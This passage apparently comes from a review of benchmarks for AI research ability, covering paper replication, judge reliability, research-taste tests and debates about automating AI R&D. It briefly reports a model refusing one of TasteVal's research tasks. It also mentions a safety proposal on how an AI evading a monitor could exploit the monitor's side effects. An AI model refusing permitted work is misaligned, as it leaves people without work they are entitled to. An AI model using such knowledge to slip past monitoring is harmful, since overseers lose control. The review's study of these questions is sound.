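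This comparison favours the people somewhat, because their figure uses the best of three attempts while o1's is an average, and because they could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. The gap is still large, and even these people matched few of the results in 48 hours. The score of 41% is therefore what a good expert managed in about a week's worth of work, not the limit of what an expert could do.

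o1 was ahead at first. It wrote a lot of code in the first hour, while the people were probably still reading, but then improved very little. The people overtook it after about 24 hours. Starace and colleagues conclude that o1 could write code quickly but couldn't work out how to improve what it had. RE-Bench showed a similar pattern, but there an agent could usually see its score and at least knew when a change had helped. In PaperBench, it had to judge its own progress against the paper.

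### How reliable is the judge?

Marking one submission by hand takes an expert tens of hours. The LLM judge, built on o3-mini, costs about $66 per submission. It grades each leaf of the rubric separately, using the paper, the requirement and the relevant files. If the submission is too long to read in full, the judge ranks the files by relevance and reads only the top ten.

Starace and colleagues check the judge against human experts' marks in a test they call *JudgeEval*. It uses the *F1 score* to measure agreement, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the leaves the judge passed that the experts also passed. Recall is the share of the leaves the experts passed that the judge also passed.

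F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the experts pass 60 leaves and the judge passes 50, including 40 of the experts' 60. Precision is 0.8, recall is 0.67 and F1 is 0.73. A judge that passed every leaf would have perfect recall, but its precision and F1 would be high only if the experts had passed nearly all of them too.

The judge's overall score was 0.83, but this varied by type of leaf, from 0.94 on results to 0.82 on execution and 0.72 on code, where random guessing would have scored 0.45. This makes sense, because comparing an output with a published finding is easier than telling whether unfamiliar code is correct by reading it. However, the agents earned nearly all their marks on code, so their scores depend mainly on the judge's least reliable verdicts. Random errors would partly cancel out over hundreds of leaves, but a tendency to accept code that merely looks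 right would raise every agent's score.

*JudgeEval* also covers only five papers, and some of the attempts were modified versions of the original authors' code, whose mistakes may differ from those in an agent's code. Starace and colleagues found that the original code was often incomplete or had bugs, so they wouldn't expect it to score 100%.

In 2025, a 12-hour run with o1 cost about $400 per paper, or $8,000 for all 20, not including marking. PaperBench therefore also introduced a cheaper variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, which skips the second run and marks only the code leaves. The agent doesn't need a graphics processor for this variant, and marking costs about $10 per paper.

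o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev, compared with 24.4% on the full benchmark in the same scaffold. Anyone comparing published scores needs to check which version they refer to. Nor is Code-Dev a good way to predict the full score. The correlation between the two was only 0.48 for o1, which means that differences in one accounted for about 23% of the variation in the other. Some of that weakness is probably due to the large differences between runs. Starace and colleagues recommend Code-Dev only as a rough first indication.

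### Reproduction from supplied code: CORE-Bench

Agents do far better when they don't have to write the code. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce results from papers in computer science, social science and medicine. In its hardest version, the agent receives the paper's code and must install its dependencies, run it and answer questions about the results, according to the leaderboard page *CORE-Bench Hard*.

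The best score on CORE-Bench in 2024 was 21%, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of research by groups of AI agents. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 95%, and the benchmark's maintainers declared it solved. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (Kapoor, 2025) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the maintainers' standard scaffold and 78% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The score rose to 95% after the maintainers checked the remaining failures by hand, corrected eight that had been wrongly marked as failures, and removed one task that had become impossible because its dataset was no longer online.

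The marking errors had gone unnoticed while agents were weak. Some answers differed from the expected ones only by rounding, and others came from a valid reading of an ambiguous question. Kapoor observes that many such errors are found only when agents are good enough to solve a task in a way its designers didn't expect. PaperBench's rubrics could have the same problem, and they have far more items that could be wrong. If so, strong agents would lose some marks because of faults in the rubric.

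CORE-Bench is easier than real reproduction because it includes only code that runs in under 45 minutes and asks about only some of each paper's results. The main advantage for agents, however, is that the original authors have already made all the implementation decisions. An agent that installs the right packages and reads the right table can succeed without understanding why the method works. The 95% score is therefore good evidence that agents could help researchers check whether published code runs and gives the reported results, but poor evidence that they could have written the code.

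### PaperBench scores in 2026

In April 2026, Chen and colleagues published results for all 20 papers. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, scored 29.5%. The best score was 33.7%, from the Chinese model GLM-5 in a scaffold called AiScientist.

AiScientist divides the work among specialist agents that read the paper, set priorities, write code and run experiments. They record their plans, results and failures in shared files so that later agents can continue where earlier ones stopped. Without these files, the score fell by 6.4 points. In the highest-scoring runs, the agents spent more of their effort checking their work and less on experiments than in the lowest-scoring runs.

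These figures are modestly higher than the 24.4% of 2025, but they aren't directly comparable because Chen and colleagues gave their agents 24 hours instead of 12 and used GPT-5.4 as the judge instead of o3-mini. In the old BasicAgent scaffold, GLM-5 scored 22.6%, barely more than the 21.0% that the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored. The small difference could reflect a stricter judge or a real lack of progress, and the only way to tell is to regrade the old submissions with the new judge.

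The human score of 41.4% covers only three papers, so comparing it with 33.7% would also be wrong. Chen and colleagues themselves compare the human score with the 21% that the best agent scored on all 20 papers. The fairer comparison for 2025 is with o1's 26.6% on the same three papers.

Stronger models have come out since April, but OpenAI's September tests no longer included PaperBench. For its December 2025 tests, OpenAI chose papers that needed less than 10 gigabytes of outside data, and it didn't let the models browse the web. GPT-5.2-Codex did better on these than any earlier OpenAI model, but on MLE-bench it did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The two benchmarks evidently measure somewhat different abilities, even though both involve a lot of machine-learning engineering.

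*SA-Bench* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) is a stricter test of the code alone. It takes 30 machine-learning papers from 2025 and extracts 1,491 specific claims about how their methods work. An LLM judge scored the agents' code against each claim from 0 to 1, without running the code. The best of 12 combinations of model and scaffold, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 0.301. In a sample of 200 verdicts, the judge agreed with human reviewers about 87% of the time.

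The agents tried to meet most of the requirements but often implemented them wrongly or left a placeholder. Hu and colleagues call this *semantic drift*, meaning that the code departs from the paper without any sign of error. The code may run perfectly but test a different method from the one in the paper.

All 12 combinations were best at copying numbers such as training settings, and worst at the experimental protocol, which covers the datasets, the measures and the other methods used for comparison. Protocol errors are serious because if an agent leaves out a comparison or uses the wrong measure, its result may not be relevant to the paper's claim, even if the method works well.

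### Partial credit and complete replications

An average PaperBench score doesn't show how often an agent fully replicates a paper. Some later benchmarks report this separately. *PRBench* (2026), which covers physics papers, gives each attempt a weighted score for components that include understanding the method, writing correct code and producing the right numbers. It separately counts complete successes, which must score above 0.9 on every component. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that none of the agents tested achieved a complete success on any paper.

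The most recent results, from October 2026, are in *PaperBenchX*. Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026) set agents 93 tasks in 12 research areas outside mainstream machine learning, from antenna design and chemistry to robotics. They call the tasks reproductions, but the agent has to build the experiment itself from the paper, using the field's own software, such as an electromagnetic wave simulator. It has between 4 and 72 hours.

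The marking resembles PaperBench's. The evaluators delete the agent's results, rerun its script on a clean machine and mark only the new output. A judge based on GPT-5.6 Sol does most of the marking, with automatic checks for details such as units and numerical accuracy. An expert first carried out each task's experiment in the same software, which shows that it can be done.

GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average score of 59.1%. But it scored above 90%, the threshold for a full reproduction, on only 13 of the 93 tasks (14%). On 71 of the tasks, none of the ten agents passed the threshold. The 59.1% can't be compared with PaperBench scores, because each of these 93 tasks covers one key experiment instead of a whole paper, and the agent receives a specification of what to deliver.

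Wu and colleagues divide each rubric into modelling, execution and validation. Validation covers the analysis of the output and whether it supports the paper's claim. On average, the agents scored 63% for modelling, 62% for execution and 43% for validation. Of the 304 attempts that scored at least 80% on both modelling and execution, only 53 passed the 90% overall threshold for success.

In 2025, agents wrote plausible code but rarely got as far as running the experiments. Current agents often run them, in specialized software, but fall short in showing that the result is right. In one task, about a device that couples light into an optical chip, GPT-6 Astra earned full marks for execution but only 42% for validation. The simulation had run properly, but its output fell well short of supporting the paper's claim.

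## Research judgment and attempts to measure it

An agent can run a simulation properly and still misjudge whether the output supports a claim. *Research judgment*, which many AI researchers call research taste, includes both choosing a claim and assessing whether results support it. Three benchmarks published since December 2025 are meant to measure this ability in language models, but their results differ considerably.

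### The parts of research judgment

Suppose a team at an AI company notices that a language model got better at arithmetic after they cleaned its training data in a new way. They first have to decide whether to spend months investigating the improvement or work on something else. If they investigate, they have to choose experiments, such as training pairs of small models on cleaned and uncleaned data, or testing whether the gain comes from one kind of document. They also have to decide what evidence would answer their question. If two identical training runs can differ by two points on an arithmetic test, a one-point gain in a single run is very weak evidence.

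Time and compute are limited, so the team has to decide how to use them. Twenty small runs may use as much compute as one large run, but they test something different. If the gain shrinks as the models get bigger, the team has to decide whether to look for an explanation or abandon the idea. If the gain persists, they have to decide when the result is good enough to use in the company's next model, since there is always another check they could run.

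Researchers define research taste in different ways. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) separates strategic taste, which covers choosing problems and noticing which anomalies deserve a closer look, from tactical taste, which covers designing experiments and interpreting the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) includes both kinds in its definition but measures only the tactical kind. *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, for the ability to judge which untested ideas are worth pursuing. Taste scores from different studies can therefore measure different abilities.

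### What scored tasks fix in advance

The benchmarks in the previous two sections leave some of these decisions to the agent and make others for it.

| Part of research judgment | Kaggle task (MLE-bench) | RE-Bench task | Paper replication (PaperBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Choosing experiments | Left to the agent | Left to the agent | Mostly fixed by the paper; the agent fills in missing details |
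| Deciding what evidence would settle the matter | Metric fixed, but the agent has to design its own checks because it can't see its score | Fixed; the agent can usually see its score | Fixed by the paper's results; the agent works out how to compare its own with them |
| Spending time and compute | Total fixed; the agent divides it up | Total fixed; the agent divides it up | Total fixed; the agent divides it up |
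| Abandoning a failing approach | The agent can drop a model but not the problem | The agent can drop a technique but not the goal | The agent can drop an experiment or faulty code but not the paper's method |
| Knowing when a result is good enough | Medal threshold fixed; the agent picks which file to submit | Reference solution fixed; the agent usually keeps improving until time runs out | Rubric fixed but hidden; the agent decides when each experiment is finished |

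Replication leaves the agent the least freedom over experiments, even though a replication looks more like a research project than a Kaggle competition does.

These benchmarks also limit the agent's freedom to abandon a project. A researcher who finds after a week that a project rests on a mistake should usually stop and do something else, but an agent that did this in any of these benchmarks would get a very low score.

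### How open-ended differs from long, hard and uncheckable

A problem can be extremely hard without being open-ended. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and that Lean's community certified it as correct the next day.

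Mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, though they had always known exactly what a proof would have to show. Finding one surely took judgment about which approaches to pursue, but nobody had to decide what to prove or whether the finished proof was good enough. Bernhard Riemann had done the more open-ended work in 1859, when he noticed a pattern and conjectured that it always held.

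In the NanoGPT Speedrun, a popular competition, entrants try to train a small language model to a set standard in as little time as possible. They can change the model's design, the training algorithm or the way the code uses the hardware, and some of their ideas may be new to the field. But entries are ranked only by training time, much as in RE-Bench's Optimize LLM Foundry task. In September, METR (2026) used a constrained version of the competition as one of five tasks for testing Claude Opus 5.5.

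A vague paper leaves more decisions to whoever replicates it. For example, a paper might report that a method "substantially" reduces errors on "a filtered subset" of a dataset without explaining the filter. Anyone who replicates it has to choose a filter and decide how large a reduction counts as substantial. If the effect doesn't appear, they also have to decide whether they chose the wrong filter or the claim is false. PaperBench removes most of these choices by screening papers and adding clarifications.

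The length of a task does not determine how much research judgment it requires. Labelling 100,000 images by hand takes months but requires very few decisions about what to do next. A researcher may need only ten minutes to decide whether an odd spike in a training curve is worth investigating, but no instructions give the right answer.

Open-ended research can produce results that are easy to check. A mathematician who is free to work on anything may end up with a proof that Lean can confirm. But a precise question, such as whether a particular safeguard will still work on AI models built five years from now, can have an answer that nobody can check in time. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) points out that a lot of AI safety research involves forecasts like this.

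A problem is *outcome-gradable* if a fixed measurement of the result can score any solution to it. The Riemann hypothesis and the speedrun both qualify. Baig and colleagues say that benchmarks such as MLE-bench, RE-Bench and PaperBench often consist of such problems. Research judgment is harder to grade because there is usually no agreed record of the right decisions, and each attempt to measure it has had to use a substitute for that record.

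### Using the field's later choices: TastyBench

One substitute is what other researchers went on to do. Mahajan and colleagues assume that a good research idea is one that other papers soon build on. They collected 200 papers on reinforcement learning for language models from early 2024 and kept the 38 that proposed new algorithms for mathematics, coding or reasoning. For each paper, they fitted a straight line to its citations over the first 15 months:

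citations(t) = a + bt

The slope, b, is the paper's *citation velocity*, the rate at which it gains citations. A language model summarized each paper's core idea without the results. A second model, the one under test, then compared the ideas in pairs and picked the project a researcher should pursue. Mahajan and colleagues turned these choices into a ranking and measured how well it correlated with the ranking by citation velocity.

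Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly, even when they were told in the prompt that only citation velocity mattered. Longer summaries didn't help much. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.525 when it could read each paper's full introduction and methods, but those sections often contain hints about how well the idea worked.

These results are weak evidence of how models compare with people, because no human experts took the test. Citations also depend on the authors' fame and computing power. Every paper in the sample had been published and cited at least 20 times, so the test can't show whether a model would recognize an idea that was going to fail. Mahajan and colleagues call citation velocity a flawed measure and conclude only that the models did not have superhuman taste.

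*IdeaTaste* (2026) also uses the field's later work, but it asks models to generate ideas instead of ranking them. It compares more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with the research that human communities in the same areas went on to do. The agents fell well short of the human communities. They were better at finding the general directions people would work on than at turning these into the concrete approaches people would try. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals didn't close the gap. This kind of comparison would count a brilliant proposal that nobody else thought of as a miss, and could count a fashionable but poor one as a match.

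Journals' decisions are another possible record. Gong and colleagues asked 11 leading models to sort management research pitches into four levels of quality, and the models did barely better than chance. Models trained on journals' publication decisions judged the pitches better than both the models without this training and human experts. This suggests that a model can learn a field's standards from examples even if it can't work them out unaided. But it learns what journals accept, which isn't always what turns out to be true or useful.

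### Using experts' opinions: TASTE

TASTE (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation) uses the preferences of experienced researchers as the ground truth. The model compares two AI safety research proposals and must identify which one a researcher preferred.

To build the dataset, Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted each one. Baig and colleagues added some questions of their own and discarded weak ones, leaving 45. The model then wrote new proposals to answer these questions, and the dataset includes three per question, 135 in total. One would test whether an AI trying to evade a monitoring system benefits from observing the system's side effects, such as delays.

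Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 (typical language-model output) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher). They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Four of them worked on each question, first alone and then in two pairs. Each pair discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. After the discussions, agreement was 68% for judgments made with strong confidence. This is each researcher's agreement with the two people in the other pair, who hadn't heard the conversation, so it can't be the result of partners persuading each other.

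Transcripts of the discussions help to explain the improvement. In 17% of 129 disagreements, the main cause was that one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 9% it was that one of them didn't know about relevant earlier work. A partner can quickly correct such mistakes, whereas averaging two scores only reduces their effect. When Baig and colleagues averaged the partners' original scores instead, agreement was 57%, no better than the 59% that strongly confident researchers reached alone.

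Other disagreements are more fundamental. In 23% of cases, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how widely a technique would work. In 21%, they weighed a proposal's importance, novelty and practicality differently. Discussion can reveal these differences, but often only doing the research could show whose expectations were right.

Across judgments of all confidence levels, agreement was 49% after discussion, slightly lower than before. Agreement improved only among strongly confident judgments, and there were only about 60 of those comparisons. Discussion may have helped mostly by showing researchers which of their opinions deserved confidence.

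For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and was strongly confident about after discussion. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. These rules left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time. This is approximate because, for many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so they combined scores from two people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. Both figures are for pairs selected for being clear-cut, and agreement on the unfiltered proposals was close to chance.

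The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kimi K3 scored 59%, Claude Opus 5 scored 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48%. Each figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so only Fable 5 can be distinguished from chance, and only narrowly. Fable 5 did better when it thought for longer, scoring 48% at its lowest effort setting.

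Part of the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers comes from one mistake. The instructions were to judge the proposals on their merits and not on how well they answered the question, but the models often did the opposite. On the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, Fable 5 was right 31% of the time when it could see the question and 47% when it couldn't, though these percentages are rough because there were so few pairs. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, it scored 69% with the questions visible, not far below the researchers' 76%. A developer could probably correct this mistake without improving the model's research judgment.

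The comparison with people has another weakness. A reader discussing *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers could talk to each other and the models could not. One of the benchmark's creators replied that it might be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader worked out that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion. Someone choosing a real four-month project would normally take longer, look up related work and ask colleagues.

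Baig and colleagues also ran a small test under more realistic conditions. In December 2025, they entered two machine-written proposals in a real selection round for the fellowship without telling the selectors. One came 37th out of 74 and the other last. The first result suggests that a model could already write a passable proposal. But people had chosen the two from 40 that the model wrote, and TASTE tests that kind of judgment.

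### Using results: TasteVal

Jaffe and Sherburn don't ask experts which ideas are good. They let a model direct a series of experiments and measure what it achieves.

The model under test, called the Researcher, describes each experiment in words. A second agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it and reports what happened. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and it may not suggest ideas or draw conclusions. If a description leaves out something important, the Coder sends it back. Human experts use the same Coder, so differences in programming skill shouldn't affect the comparison. Splitting the work doesn't seem to lower models' performance, since Opus 4.8 did about equally well as a Researcher directing a separate Coder and as a single agent doing everything.

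Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that models can't train on them, but they have published an example they didn't use. In it, the Researcher has to select 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about five billion, drawn from raw web pages in nine languages. A small language model trained on the selection should predict unseen text as accurately as possible. The Researcher could try different spam filters, change the balance between languages, or repeat the scarce documents in Zulu and Basque. It has 40 hours of computing time on one graphics processor.

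The human standard comes from 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each was paid to read up on the subject for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became that task's standard.

The main measure is the *compute multiplier*:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs to reach score s / computing time the model needs to reach score s

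Here s is the final score of the expert or the model, whichever did worse. If the expert finishes with a certain score after 40 hours, and the model had already reached that score after 20, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. A multiplier below 1 means the model was less efficient than the expert. The last column of the table compares final scores regardless of speed, on a scale where a deliberately simple solution counts as 0 and the expert's as 1.

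| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% confidence interval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 0.31–1.09 | 0.92 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole interval lies above 1. It refused to do one of the eight tasks, but limiting the comparison to the other seven gives almost the same result, 2.25. The comparison, if anything, favors the experts, since their figure uses the best attempt on each task and a model's is an average over six attempts. Each attempt by the model cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

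The last column shows a smaller advantage. Opus 5.5 needed less than half the experts' computing time to match them but finished only 14% ahead. Since December 2025, the best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months, while their final scores have doubled only about every 15 months. Forecasters who rely on the compute multiplier will therefore expect much faster progress than those who rely on final scores.

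The tasks give models plenty of practice at choosing experiments and dividing a budget. In the transcripts, the models were weaker than the experts at other parts of judgment. The strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much results varied from run to run, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to luck. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, so it seldom dropped an idea partway through.

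More thinking seems to improve research judgment. In one variant, Opus 5 had to keep thinking between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It then often predicted results and listed the conditions under which it would stop an experiment. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, though the data are also consistent with no improvement.

Predicting results is useful in itself, because a researcher who already knows how an experiment will turn out needn't run it. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with the earlier results from the same attempts, and asked them to predict each experiment's score. Random variation between runs limits how accurate any prediction can be. The best models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of always predicting no change in score and that limit.

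In the main experiment, the Researcher can see its score on a set of validation data, so it knows whether it is making progress. Jaffe and Sherburn removed this score in versions of four tasks. The Researcher knew that someone would score its work but not how, so it had to devise its own test of success. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the effect, and the experts had worked with the score visible, so the lower figures understate how the models compare with people. Still, the drop suggests that much of the measured judgment depends on someone else having decided what counts as success.

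The tasks also don't seem to require original ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the solutions that other models submitted. Most followed a known recipe or combined known techniques. None of the 540, and none of the human solutions, contained a component that was new to the literature. A Researcher can therefore beat the experts on these tasks by choosing and combining existing methods more efficiently.

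### Why TASTE and TasteVal can disagree

TASTE suggests that the best models are barely better than chance at judging research, but TasteVal suggests they are better than experts. Both evaluated seven of the same models at similar settings.

| Model | TASTE: agreement with experts (%) | TasteVal: compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54 | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 0.50 |
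| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51 | 1.29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48 | 0.59 |
| Kimi K3 | 59 | 0.45 |

Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5, the compute multiplier rose more than tenfold, but agreement with the experts didn't improve. The TASTE scores are too noisy to rule out a modest gain. But if both benchmarks measured the same ability, such a large change in one would probably be visible in the other.

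TASTE and TasteVal differ mainly in what counts as correct. Suppose the experts prefer proposal A and a model prefers proposal B, which would have led to the more important discovery. TASTE marks the model wrong, because nobody carried out either project. A model with better judgment than the experts would lose points wherever it disagreed with them. TasteVal credits an experiment that improves the score, even if every expert would have dismissed it. It can therefore measure judgment beyond the human level, but only on problems where a score exists.

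The benchmarks also cover different parts of research judgment. In TASTE, the model reads two short descriptions and decides which project to start. In TasteVal, somebody else has chosen the project, and a typical model proposes more than 20 experiments and learns from each result. It can recover from a poor first guess after a few hours of computing, whereas a team that picks the wrong project may not find out for months.

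Training may widen the gap. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, the same creator distinguishes taste in research that is easy to verify from taste in research that is hard to verify. Developers can build many easily verified tasks and train models on them, so taste in that kind of research should improve quickly. It is uncertain whether the improvement carries over to research that is hard to verify.

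When Jaffe and Sherburn restated their three-month doubling time in terms of general capability and put it into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress, the estimated chance that better research taste alone could make AI progress keep accelerating rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that the ability to choose problems improves as fast as the ability to design experiments. TasteVal doesn't measure the choice of problems. TASTE comes closer to measuring it, and its results so far show no clear improvement from one generation of models to the next.

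## The argument from high scores to research ability

Anyone who takes rising benchmark scores as a sign that AI will soon do research is relying on four premises:

1. A high score means that the agent did the work the task was meant to require.
2. The tasks cover most of what research consists of.
3. As scores rise, real research speeds up.
4. An agent that is good at scored tasks will also be good at open questions.

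The smaller the part of research that the tasks cover, the more the argument depends on the skill carrying over to the rest. This section examines the claims about coverage and real research (2 and 3), and the next two examine the claims about the score and open questions (1 and 4).

### The case that research is mostly engineering

In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement. He didn't expect this in 2026, but he thought that within a year or two someone might show a model training its successor from start to finish. That model would probably be well short of the best, since the best models cost far more and take many people to build.

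Clark argues that AI research only occasionally advances through an idea that changes the field, such as the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. Most of the time, researchers take a system that works, give it more data or computing power, see what breaks, fix it and scale it up again. They also run many variations of earlier experiments. Clark calls most of this work "meat and potatoes" engineering. If he is right, an AI that never had an original idea could still improve itself, though more slowly than one that did.

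He then cites benchmarks that each test some part of this routine. On SWE-Bench, where models fix real problems in open-source software, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% in 2026. The length of task that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a person would need, rose from 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026. Many of a researcher's tasks, such as cleaning data or launching an experiment, take only a few hours. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to speed up the training of a small language model. The average speedup rose from 2.9x in May 2025 to 52x in April 2026, and a person would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

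The results were less impressive on PostTrainBench, where agents improve small language models through further training. The best agents scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for the versions the models' developers made. Clark still counts this as a sign of progress, because those developers are among the best in the field.

Clark knows that every benchmark has flaws, so he relies on the trend across all of them. This deals well with flaws that differ from one benchmark to the next, such as leaked answers in one and a weak human comparison in another, but it doesn't help with a flaw they all share. For each of these benchmarks, someone had to specify in advance what success would look like, so adding more of them can't show how much of research can't be specified that way.

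His own conclusion is more careful than the forecast suggests. He thinks that AI can already automate much, perhaps all, of AI engineering, but that it's unclear how much of AI research this leaves to automate. He also wrote that AI couldn't yet invent radical new ideas, and that its early successes in mathematics might be exceptions. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 makes his remark about new ideas look dated, but it doesn't show that AI will have similar success in AI research.

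### What researchers said would convince them

AI researchers can at least say how much of their own work such tests cover. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers and engineers for the research group Epoch AI and showed them examples of tests then under development. In one, an agent had to debug code for graphics processors, and in another it had to implement sparse attention, which reduces the computation a language model needs to relate the words in a text to one another.

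Six of the eight predicted that AI able to solve such tests could automate a significant part of AI research and development. Some described their work in ways that suggest such an agent might take over half of their hours. The other two objected that research depends on harder, more open-ended tasks.

Five of the eight researchers suggested measuring how much AI tools increase researchers' productivity. The two who expected the most automation clearly preferred tests of agents working alone, while the two who expected the least were most in favor of measuring productivity. The researchers' views about what would count as good evidence were therefore related to what they already expected to happen.

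In 2024, some researchers also proposed harder tests, such as improving a dataset over several rounds or working out a scaling law from existing experiments. Later benchmarks include similar tasks. RE-Bench has its Scaling Law Experiment, and the published example from TasteVal is about choosing training data. Agents now do well on both benchmarks, so they have passed tests close to some of those the researchers proposed.

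However, Owen also found that high-level planning takes relatively little of researchers' time but is crucial to a project's productivity. A week spent choosing a question can determine whether the next six months of engineering are useful. Even if engineering takes most of researchers' time, as Clark's argument suggests, tests of engineering could miss much of what makes research succeed. All eight interviewees expected automation over the following five years to centre on implementation, such as coding and debugging, rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results.

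### How much the rest of the work slows things down

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, accept that agents will speed up narrow, verifiable tasks but doubt that this will lead to explosive progress. Both of them worked on the shadow evaluations, in which agents did the engineering and reviewers rejected the papers. They argue that if many obstacles remain, the slowest part of research will set the pace, and they appeal to *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computer engineering about how much a whole job speeds up when only part of it does:

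overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original time taken by the part that speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 80 of them spent on engineering. If agents do the engineering 100 times faster, those 80 days shrink to 0.8 of a day. The work that agents can't do still takes 20 days, so the project takes 20.8 days, and the overall speedup is about 4.8. Those 20 days are now 96% of the project. Even if the engineering took no time, the speedup would be only 5.

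A speedup of 4.8 across the whole field would fit almost five years of progress into one, so it isn't the small gain that Kapoor and Narayanan expect in a world with many stubborn bottlenecks. The gain is small only when p, the share of the work that agents can speed up, is small. If p is 20%, making that part 100 times faster gives an overall speedup of 1.25. If p is half, as some of Owen's interviews suggest, the overall speedup can't exceed 2. Amdahl's law therefore can't settle Kapoor and Narayanan's disagreement with Clark, which is largely about the size of p.

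The formula also assumes that researchers keep working in the same way. Faster engineering might let them rely less on judgment, because a team that can test 50 ideas in a week has less need to pick the best one beforehand. That would raise the overall speedup. But every test uses computing power, and faster coding doesn't supply more of it. Kapoor and Narayanan list computing power among the likely bottlenecks, along with data from real-world experiments and obstacles that nobody has noticed yet because something else is holding progress back. For example, AI companies didn't see the need for new power supplies until they started spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

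They make an exception for work on the speed and efficiency of existing AI systems, where success is easy to verify and agents have already helped a lot. This exception could be important because more efficient training allows more experiments on the same chips, which would ease one of the bottlenecks they describe.

Outsiders have no good estimate of p. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) observe in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that current benchmarks mainly test software engineering and mostly leave out how researchers come up with ideas and choose between them. They recommend that companies track how their researchers divide their time, along with other measures such as how much research spending goes on computing and how often AI makes high-stakes decisions. Records of researchers' time would show which work agents had taken over and what was left for people.

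### What OpenAI and Anthropic see in their own research

The third premise, that rising scores show up in real research, is easier to check because some companies now publish figures about their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the most detailed figures. At the start of the year, the median researcher, ranked by use of agents, made only modest use of them. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day at customer prices, and one in ten researchers was using more than $7,000 worth.

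The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. Researchers were using Codex, the company's coding agent, more, but they also had much more computing power than in 2025, and the figures don't show how much each contributed to the increase. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* also points out that the ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays to each human workday doesn't establish a similar gain in productivity.

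OpenAI's figures on completed tasks are more informative because they cover work that researchers wanted done, not test questions. The company used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and success rates generally rose between January and July. This is good evidence that better scores have come with more useful agents, but people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

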